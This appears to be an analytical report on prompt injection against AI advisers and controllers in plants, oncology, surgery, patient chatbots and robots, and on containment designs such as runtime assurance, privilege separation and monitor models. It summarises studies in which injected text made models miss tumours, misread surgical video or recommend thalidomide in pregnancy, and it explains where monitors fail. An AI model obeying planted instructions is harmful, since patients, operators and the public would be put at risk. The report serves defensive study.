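A reliable assistant can lead operators to check its recommendations less carefully. If it is wrong once in 500 recommendations, an operator who checks them all will find 499 correct ones for every error, and is unlikely to check the last as carefully as the first. An attacker can also choose the moment, such as a night shift when several alarms are going off. CISA points out that false alarms from the AI add to operators' workload, so even an attack that only made an assistant produce more of them could distract operators from a real fault.

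The Siemens tool that drafts controller code raises the same issue in engineering. An engineer who checked every line as carefully as a stranger's code would lose some of the time the tool saves. Code has an advantage over advice given in a control room because the engineer can run it on a test system first.

To help staff catch AI errors, CISA and its partners recommend training them to compare AI output with other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also suggest asking for AI outputs that explain how the system reached its decision, but are unsure whether current explanation tools are adequate for plants. The experiments on Alpamayo support that doubt, since the model's stated reason could remain sensible even when its path was wrong.

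### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue Model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the office. CISA and its partners use it to show where AI typically runs.

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small predictive models on some modern controllers |
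| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory systems for one process | Predictive models that detect early signs of faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the archive of past measurements | Predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents, sometimes using data exported from the plant |

Predictive models, which are narrow components, are mostly found in levels 0 to 3, and language models in levels 4 and 5.

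The lower levels of plant control systems were often poorly protected long before language models. Many older controllers execute any correctly formed command that reaches them. The standard version of Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still widely used, has no way to check who sent a message. Plants compensate by separating the levels, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't easily reach a controller. But an attacker who has reached the control network may not need to mislead a language model, because they can send commands directly to the equipment.

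An assistant adds little for an attacker who is already on the control network, but it could help an outsider who can't open a valve directly. The outsider might get text into something the assistant reads, such as a supplier's manual or an emailed fault report, and could influence the process that way.

The connections an assistant needs can also do harm, even if nobody misleads the model. CISA and its partners are particularly concerned about AI that creates new paths reachable from the internet, and they note that some plant devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. Each such connection weakens the separation that older controllers depend on.

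### The guidance from nine agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It lists prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI, and its firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The stated reason is reliability: a model can invent plausible but false information, so the warning would apply even without an attacker.

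Their main advice on network design is to let data flow out of the plant but not back in. The plant pushes selected measurements to the AI system, preferably over a one-way link, and gives it no standing access to the control network. A model in the office can then analyse a pump's vibration but has no connection for sending the pump commands.

One-way links are a strong defence against a model that an attacker has taken over, but an operator can still bypass every network boundary by reading the model's advice on an office screen and acting on it in the control room. The links also don't filter data by meaning, so the model would receive any text planted in a fault report from the plant. The design still helps because the attacker has to persuade a person to act.

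CISA and its partners also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and they advise owners to set thresholds for when that should happen. A performance threshold should work well for a model that gradually gets worse, but an attack that produces a single bad recommendation may not trigger it. Manual control also requires staff who still know how to run the plant, and over-reliance on AI erodes those skills.

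They advise particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved. They also want plants to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and to record its actions under its own identity. When the AI is only an adviser, the log of inputs and outputs is probably more useful after an accident than the record of actions, since the command that caused the damage will be recorded under the operator's name.

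Some products don't fit neatly into the levels where the agencies place language models. Honeywell's assistant runs on the plant's control system, which seems to put it closer to level 2 or 3 than to the office network. Code from the Siemens tool ends up on a controller at level 1. A model can therefore affect equipment at lower levels of the network than the one it runs on.

The guidance reports no trials of attacks on plant assistants, so it can't show how often planted text would lead to bad advice. Medical researchers have measured this for several models.

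### Hidden text in cancer images

Decision-support software gives a clinician information or a recommendation, while other medical devices act on the body. An insulin pump delivers a drug, and a surgical robot moves instruments, usually by reproducing a surgeon's hand movements. As in plants, devices that act on the body have had security flaws that did not involve general models. In 2019 the FDA warned that somebody nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings, and Medtronic recalled the pumps.

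The medical studies of prompt injection test models that give advice. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four VLMs on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image, with or without an added instruction to overlook the tumour. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before, for a total of 594 attacks.

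| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In the study, the attack's success rate, measured only by the increase in missed tumours, ranged from 33% to 67%. Text in the preceding image did less harm than text in the request or in the image itself.

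Some of the added text was so faint or small that a person would hardly notice it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, this text worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of tumours when the text was faint, compared with 58% when it was clear.

An attacker would have to alter the image or the request before it reached the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a request. Such tampering is harder than leaving a note on a table, but it doesn't require access to the model.

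The results are weak evidence of how the models available in late 2026 would behave, since all four models date from 2024 and there were only three cases of each image type. Even without an attacker, the models missed 17% to 41% of tumours that the researchers had chosen for being visually suspicious, so the models were not reliable enough for this job. Every image contained cancer, so the study can't show whether text could make a model report a tumour that wasn't there.

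#### How much the doctor's own reading matters

Because the tumours were obvious, a doctor who checked the image would probably find them, but one who read only the model's report would have no reason to suspect anything. Looking for the tampering would be much less effective when the inserted text is almost invisible.

The following calculation illustrates how much this could matter, using GPT-4o's figures from the study and invented figures for the doctor. Suppose a doctor working alone misses 5% of tumours, and always finds a tumour that the model reports. Suppose also the doctor's misses are independent of the model's, unless the model's report influences the doctor.

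| How the image is read | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 5% | 5% |
| Doctor reads independently, and either can report a tumour | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| A "healthy" report from the model makes the doctor miss 20% | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Nobody checks the model | 22% | 89% |

If the doctor reads the images independently of the model, adding the model reduces missed tumours even when an attacker has manipulated it. In this case the model can't make the doctor miss anything, though the comparison leaves out the harm from false alarms. If a reassuring report makes the doctor less careful, the model still helps slightly in ordinary use but more than triples the missed tumours under attack.

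In that third case, the hospital as a whole would miss more tumours than a doctor alone only if attackers altered more than about one image in 22, which is hard to imagine. A patient targeted by an attacker would still face the 17.8% risk. An average over all patients can therefore make the adviser look safe while obscuring most of what an attacker could do with it.

#### Asking a second model

Clusmann and colleagues also tested whether software could do the checking. They tried instructing the model to behave ethically, adding a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and could replace the first answer, and doing both together. None of these worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

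A second check by the same model worked much better at the Singapore sorting table than in the medical case, possibly because the model could compare the plan with the operator's command. The medical request was only to describe an image, so the second model had to judge the same altered image on its own. Clusmann and colleagues suggest keeping human experts involved in critical decisions, which is sensible as long as the experts look at the image themselves.

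### Text in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), a related group, tested models in a setting where people have much less time to check the models' answers. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, they gave four vision-language models 100 short clips from operations and endoscopies. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, polyps and surgical sponges. The attacks put misleading text in the request or on the video.

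| Model | Correct without an attack | Correct with text in the request | Correct with text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less, though for some models the effect depended on when it appeared. Qwen's accuracy fell to 39% when the text came early in the clip and to 59% when it came late. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant throughout, and its answers occasionally included a warning that text on the video looked inconsistent.

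False text could change the models' answers in either direction. On ten clips with visible bleeding, false text indicating that there was none reduced accuracy from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 42% for Qwen. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when false text indicated that there was bleeding. That is far below chance, so the text was effectively determining Qwen's answer.

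Text disguised as ordinary device information was usually less effective than an obvious overlay, but o4-mini-high did equally badly with both. A surgeon is unlikely to suspect the disguised text, because operating room screens often display device information.

The surgeon's ability to correct the model depends on the task. A surgeon watching the same video can see that a vessel is bleeding, whatever the software reports. A wrong sponge count is harder to catch, partly because automation lets staff spend less effort counting, and because nobody can see a sponge left inside once the wound is closed. Zhang and colleagues mention a sponge left in the patient as a possible result of an attack on counting tools.

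Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With the same misleading text on the video, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The test used so few clips that neither change is very reliable. They conclude that the attack disrupts the model's perception and not just its final answer, because the intermediate assessments were wrong too. They may be right, but the model could also have perceived the blood correctly and written assessments that matched the false text.

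These VLMs performed about as well as published specialist models at detecting bleeding and assessing skill. Neither the cancer study nor the surgical study reports running its attacks on a specialist model. Such a model probably could not follow written instructions, but it might be easier to fool with altered pixels. Like most of the driving research, the two studies show that general models are vulnerable but not that narrow ones are safer.

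### Advice that goes straight to patients

A patient who consults a chatbot may act on its advice without a professional checking it. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) used three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate 216 conversations in which patients described problems such as a headache, diabetes or nausea in pregnancy. In half the conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message that promoted an unsuitable treatment, sometimes with fabricated research to support it.

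The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in every attacked conversation, and Claude did so in 30 of 36. The paper also gives a rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but bases it on 36 conversations, although its list of scenarios implies 45. The overall rate is therefore more dependable.

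The simulated patients then asked whether the treatment was safe. In 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%), the adviser's next answer still included the unsafe recommendation. Many patients can do little more on the spot than ask the adviser to check itself.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tested a refined version of the attack on three of that year's leading models. In the one scenario they used, they tried to get each model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack worked in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack. Five conversations per model are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the problem was not limited to small, cheap models.

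This study is weaker evidence about general models because its attacker has a lot of access. In the October test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it was sent. Code with that much control could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen or alter an ordinary health website. The model's weakness would matter more if the attacker controlled only part of what the model read, such as a web page it looked up. Lee and colleagues mention compromised plug-ins and retrieval systems as possible routes, but they inserted the text into the patient's own messages.

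### Which medical advisers US rules cover

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also advise a healthcare professional who can review the basis for the advice. A language model that read a patient's notes and suggested a treatment to the doctor might therefore be excluded, but a model that searched scans for cancer would count as a device however carefully a doctor checked it.

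The exclusion also affects security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), special duties apply to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Their makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), recommends what makers should document. The duties are general, so they cover a device with a language model as they would any other.

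Software that isn't legally a device is also exempt from those duties. Part of the justification is that a professional can review the basis for the software's advice, but automation bias undermines this kind of check. A hospital can still set its own security requirements when it buys such software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exclusion. It issued new guidance on 6 January, then replaced it on the 29th with another version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how the guidance treats urgent decisions. A JD Supra article says that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. The National Law Review found that the FDA had removed most of the wording that said so, and would instead consider time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the advice independently. That seems reasonable,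 though less predictable than a fixed rule. STAT's opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without the FDA examining them.

#### Whether an authorised device lets a general model act

No FDA-authorised device identified so far lets a general model act directly on a patient. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, which includes language models.

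UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, seems to conflict with that statement. The company describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model, so the disagreement may be about what counts as part of the device.

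UpDoc's design limits what the language model can do. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses and the rule for adjusting them. Patients can report their blood glucose by voice or text, and a fixed algorithm, not the language model, calculates the dose. The patient then decides whether to follow the instruction. If the conversational part recorded a reading wrongly, the algorithm could calculate a dose from the wrong number, although the clinician's maximum would still apply. According to the FDA's summary, later changes must preserve the fixed dosing logic, and data imported from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand.

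Devices that deliver treatment automatically are in a separate class. One example is Insulet's SmartAdjust technology, which the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that product classifies as an automated glycemic controller. Such a controller uses glucose readings to adjust a pump's insulin delivery without waiting for the patient to approve each change. It is vulnerable to false readings but not to misleading text.

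It is hard to tell from public records how many devices contain a general model. The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their summaries and classifications, so it could easily miss a device like UpDoc. The agency acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and in 2025 it planned to look for ways to label devices that use foundation models.

General models also reach patients outside the normal authorisation process. The TEMPO pilot programme exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data on how their products work in practice. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. In January, Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions autonomously, which goes beyond advice, though no machine delivers the drug.

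#### Rules still to come

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for views and sets no policy. It bases risk largely on the model's role. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), risk generally rises as software directs its user more strongly or acts by itself, and as the consequences of an error become more serious. Under that approach, a model whose users always follow its recommendations should perhaps be rated as riskier than an ordinary adviser.

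The paper also proposes assessing generative devices partly as medicine assesses doctors, with exams and supervision, because such a device may have too many possible inputs to test every one. Exams could show how well a model performs with ordinary patients, but they would reveal little about deliberate attacks unless the examiners included some. In the cancer study, for example, GPT-4o usually read the images correctly, but its miss rate was 89% when the same images came with misleading text.

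Device makers that build on another company's model have a further problem, because the developer may change the model after the FDA has reviewed the device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA asks how to handle such updates and whether software agents could do some of the monitoring once a device is in use. MedTech Dive describes a proposal under which developers of general models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them. If a developer took part, the FDA could learn more about its model than the device maker knows.

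Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, which were due by 19 October. The FDA has yet to issue guidance.

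## Whether the rest of the system can contain a misled model

A doctor or plant operator can sometimes catch a model's bad advice before anything happens. When a general model moves a machine directly, other software has to catch its mistakes. The main reply to worries about a wider attack surface is that this software can catch them, and that even a model that can be misled by any sign it reads does little harm if the rest of the machine limits its actions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. The model proposes actions, and separate components determine which reach the motors.

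Engineers relied on the rest of a system to contain a faulty component long before general models existed. How well this works against misleading text depends on whether the other components can detect the kind of mistake the text causes.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual starting point is Simplex, a design the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

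Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, no matter how unreliable the fast program is.

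Machines that move are harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. This is the basis of runtime assurance, which works roughly like this:

1. The complex controller, such as a general model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses sensor readings and a model of the machine's physics to predict where the action would lead.
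3. If the simple, verified controller could keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead, even if it looks foolish.
4. If not, a switching rule hands control to the simple controller, which might brake, hover or level the wings.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is comfortably within its limits.

Sha's examples include the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software was new and complex, so engineers added a second controller based on control laws from the older 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the older laws can handle. Another is a hospital pump that gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's behavior.

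The method has worked in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled it level and pulled it up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16. Their system gradually blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The pilot is a fairly good stand-in for a model misled by an attacker, since the system works the same way whatever the reason for a bad command. But all of these limits are on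 quantities that the aircraft can measure without interpreting a scene.

### When the guarantee survives a hostile model

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does. In their analysis, a gate computes the full set of permitted actions at each step, without using anything the model supplies. The machine carries out the model's proposal only if it is in that set, and otherwise uses the fallback. The probability of breaking a safety limit within *T* steps is then at most

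*α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α<sub>T</sub>* + *η*

where *α<sub>t</sub>* is the largest chance that the permitted set at step *t* contains an unsafe action, and *η* is the risk left over from the original safety analysis. Nothing in the formula depends on the model. An attacker who controlled it completely could make the machine useless but couldn't raise the limit on risk. This is the strongest theoretical support for containment.

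It is easy to build a gate that doesn't qualify, though. Many gates test each proposal separately, and planners often try again after a rejection. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, then even without an attacker, a model that makes 10 unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and a model that makes 50 has a 92% chance.

Small risks also add up over time. For example, a hypothetical gate that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour, so a risk of one in a million per decision adds up to at most 7.2% per hour. The true risk could be much lower, but the formula wouldn't show it. Wan and colleagues recommend a gate that uses no randomness in its calculations, so that the only statistical risk comes from estimating the machine's state.

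The guarantee also fails if an attacker can reach the motors without going through the gate. The software flaws that BT6 found in the Unitree robot dog might allow this.

### A filter on a robot arm

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a safety filter affects a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm. The filter treats every object except the one the arm is reaching for as an obstacle, and changes each movement as little as possible to keep the robot's hand clear of them. If it finds no safe movement, it makes an emergency stop. The table averages the paper's results over four groups of tasks.

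| Obstacle | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 87.6% | 23.6% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 31.3% | 57.8% | 71.1% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

On average, the filter prevented most collisions without reducing the number of completed tasks, but in the group with the longest tasks, completion fell by 9.5 to 18 percentage points. The filter took 49.3 milliseconds per step, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres. That was just within the 50 milliseconds available, on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards.

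Even with the filter, about a quarter of runs had a collision. The filter protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit things. Park and colleagues describe its margin as practical rather than formally guaranteed. It is a useful safeguard but not the verified controller Sha had in mind.

The filter identifies the target from the VLA's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its output. If a misleading note made the VLA reach for the wrong object, the filter would probably stop treating that object as an obstacle and let the hand reach it, while still preventing collisions with other objects.

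### A smooth landing on the wrong roof

Suppose a drone is carrying blood samples to a hospital roof, and a sign on the building next door misleads its general model into landing there instead. The drone descends slowly, avoids the aerials and touches down gently, but it delivers the samples to the wrong building.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles | Pass |
| Speed of descent | Pass |
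| Altitude | Pass |
| Within the permitted flying area | Pass, if the area includes both roofs |
| Landing point matches the delivery order | Fail |

Collision, speed and altitude checks limit how the drone moves, and its movement was fine. Its goal was wrong, so only a limit on which goals it may pursue could catch the error. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that a controller can respect every physical constraint while carrying out an unsafe goal, and that safety measures at the control level can't correct the earlier mistake.

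Wan and colleagues have a second result that shows why better motion checks wouldn't help. Suppose two situations call for different decisions. Let *α* be the chance that the gate permits something it shouldn't, 1 − *β* how often it has to permit the right action to be useful, and *δ* how well its data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

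A gate that receives only speed, altitude and distance from obstacles gets the same data for a landing on the right roof as for one on the wrong roof. If landing on the wrong roof counts as a violation, *δ* is therefore 0, and a gate that permits the wrong roof at most 1% of the time can permit the right one at most 1% of the time. To do better, it needs information that distinguishes the two roofs.

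For a delivery, that information is easy to supply. The order contains the hospital's address, and the gate can compare it with the drone's satellite position. In effect, this turns the purpose into a limit on motion, a virtual fence around one roof. The F-16 enforced such a fence even when its pilot tried to cross it. A painted sign would then not be enough, because an attacker would have to alter the order or fake the satellite signal.

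An emergency landing is much harder to check because there is no address to compare. In the simulated test by Burbano and colleagues, the right roof was the clear one. Zheng and colleagues use "select a safe landing site" as an example of a requirement that is imprecise until someone specifies the context, the uncertainties and the assumptions about the surroundings.

A gate for emergency landings would have to interpret the scene. If it used another general model, the same sign might mislead both models. A narrow component trained only to detect people and debris couldn't follow the sign's text, although a pattern might fool it. The attacker would then need both a sign that misleads the general model and a pattern that fools the narrow component, so keeping the old technology beside the new seems clearly worthwhile here.

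In the survey by Liu and colleagues, far more defences involve the action interface than involve signs and screens. At the action interface, an order to land on the wrong roof looks like any other landing order.

### Separating reading from commanding

Privilege separation gives the job of reading untrusted material to a component that can't issue commands, so the material can't directly trigger one.

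*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of this kind called CaMeL, which protects software agents that handle emails and databases. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before any untrusted material arrives. A quarantined model reads that material and returns values, such as a date or a summary, but can't use any tools that take action. The program passes these values along without showing them to the privileged model. A value can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

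On a benchmark with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. The remaining problem was that one agent could put untrusted text into its request to another, which then treated the text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a successful attack of this kind even though every agent was individually protected. When they sent trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, the success rate fell to 0.0%. The agents also became less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

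These rates are much lower than those achieved by training a model to rank its sources, and the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But the values the quarantined model reports can still be false. If a prank sign leads it to report that a road is closed, the program will do whatever it is written to do for a closed road.

In a car, this might be an acceptable result. The planner could include a branch for closed roads and none for roadside offers, so a sign could block a route without choosing a destination. The handwritten detour board is again the difficult case, because following it means taking directions that weren't in the plan. Carmakers want general models largely to handle situations nobody anticipated, but privilege separation relies on the planner anticipating them. The design also requires reading and planning to be separate, and a VLA that turns camera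 images directly into a path has no obvious boundary between them.

### General models as monitors

A general model can also monitor for problems while another system drives. In 2023, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues used a language model to look for scenes in which familiar objects have an unfamiliar meaning, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. An ordinary detector may recognise the lights correctly and still make the car stop for them. In 2024, some of the same researchers paired a fast detector of unusual scenes with a slower language model that chose a response, while the robot's controller kept several escape routes open. This addressed the main practical problem at the time, that language models took too long to respond.

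RoboGuard uses a language model to check a robot's plans as well as the scene around it. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The model receives these rules, a description of the robot and a map of its surroundings, but never the user's request. It turns the rules into exact constraints for that place, such as a region the robot must not enter. Conventional software then checks the plan against these constraints and replaces it if it breaks any.

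Under RoboPAIR attacks, the unguarded planner produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time and the guarded one 2.3%. When the attacks adapted to the guard, the guarded planner's rate rose only to between 2.5% and 5.2%, and it was highest when the attacker could inspect the guard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, the guard blocked all the attacks that had previously worked, and the robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. Each check needed one extra call to a language model.

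These are good results, particularly because Ravichandran and colleagues included adaptive attacks. Most of the remaining failures came from missing constraints, for instance when the guard's model didn't classify a hammer as a possible weapon. Given a set of constraints, the conventional software can guarantee only that a plan obeys them.

However, the attacks all came through the user's request, which the guard's model never receives. A misleading sign would come through the camera and might affect the map the guard relies on. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause failures. So the experiment supports separating the monitor from the attacker's input, but doesn't show that a general model can safely monitor a scene the attacker has altered.

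Park and colleagues found a warning signal inside the VLA that takes less computation. In about 89% of pairs of one successful and one failed run, the VLA attended more strongly to the correct object early in the successful run. Using this signal requires knowing which object is correct, which a misled robot gets wrong. Measuring how concentrated the attention was, wherever it fell in the image, was less reliable, at 76%.

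#### Making the monitor stop the machine

A monitor can do less harm if it can only slow or stop the machine. An attacker who fools the monitor then can't choose where the machine goes, but can still disable it. In Steinberg and Gal's test, false spoken warnings disabled a household robot.

For a delivery robot on a pavement, a needless stop is mostly a nuisance. A car in fast traffic could cause a crash by stopping, so its fallback needs to include pulling over somewhere safe. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and then it has to choose somewhere to land. If the attacker's sign is still in view, the fallback has to make the same choice of roof that the general model got wrong. Engineers could avoid this by choosing a few landing sites before take-off, though the drone would then need to stay within reach of one.

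### Whether safe steps add up to a safe result

In their February 2026 survey, Ma and colleagues argue that individually safe actions can combine into an unsafe result. For example, a robot may tighten every bolt correctly but in an order that leaves the assembly weak. They conclude that checking individual actions, or individual layers of a system, can't make the whole system safe.

Runtime assurance directly addresses part of this problem. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states, in which a machine is obeying the rules now, from safe states, in which it can keep obeying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in a safe state because braking can't prevent a crash. A proper monitor permits a step only if the machine can stay safe indefinitely from the resulting state. If the car starts in a safe state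 and the model of the car is accurate, no sequence of permitted steps can lead to a crash.

So Ma and colleagues are right about checks that consider each action in isolation, but their claim is too broad for checks that look ahead. It can also be too broad for groups of machines. Distributed Simplex, a design described in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), gives each machine its own safeguard, designed so that the group's safety follows from how the local guarantees interact.

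The reply works only for hazards that somebody has included in the description of the machine's state. The robot in the earlier example, which pours bleach into a cup and later uses the cup for coffee, never collides with anything. If the monitor recorded what each cup had contained, much as PROTEA tracks changes to a room, checking each step would again be enough to catch the hazard. But an engineer would first have to think of tracking the contents of cups, and a general-purpose robot will meet many objects nobody thought of. Separately protected CaMeL agents had a similar problem. Each agent tracked which data were untrusted, but that information was lost when the data moved to the next agent.

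### Being cautious without being useless

A monitor that intervenes too early wastes much of what the general model can do. Singletary and colleagues note that systems that switch fully to a backup manoeuvre often sacrifice the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) similarly found that simpler filters on a real robot arm reduced failures in some situations but made the robot stall more often.

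Part of the problem is computing power. Calculating the safe limits during operation is more precise but can overload a small robot's computer. An engineer who calculates them in advance has to allow for bad conditions that may not be present when the robot runs, so the monitor intervenes more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes doing most of the work in advance and adjusting the limits to current conditions. It reports tests in simulation and on a small wheeled robot.

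Limits stated in words seem to be harder to enforce than limits stated in numbers. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that take safety instructions in ordinary language. With one version of the filter, collision rates were 44% to 46% on one task and 66% to 72% on another, depending on how the filter chose a safe action. These rates don't measure how much the filter helped, but they are far too high for a system that people work beside.

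These methods are also not yet standard practice. Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal verification together with runtime monitoring in all four fields they reviewed, including power systems and autonomous vehicles. For industrial advice, *ADMITBench* (2026) treats a language model's recommendation as untrusted until an independent evaluator accepts it, but it is a benchmark and doesn't protect a working plant.

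Liu and colleagues point out that checking meaning thoroughly conflicts with the speed machines need. The conflict is less severe for goals than for movements, because goals change less often. A drone picks a landing site perhaps once per flight and can hover for several seconds while a slower system checks the choice. A car following a temporary detour at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres every second, so it would have to slow down before the turn to give the check time to finish.
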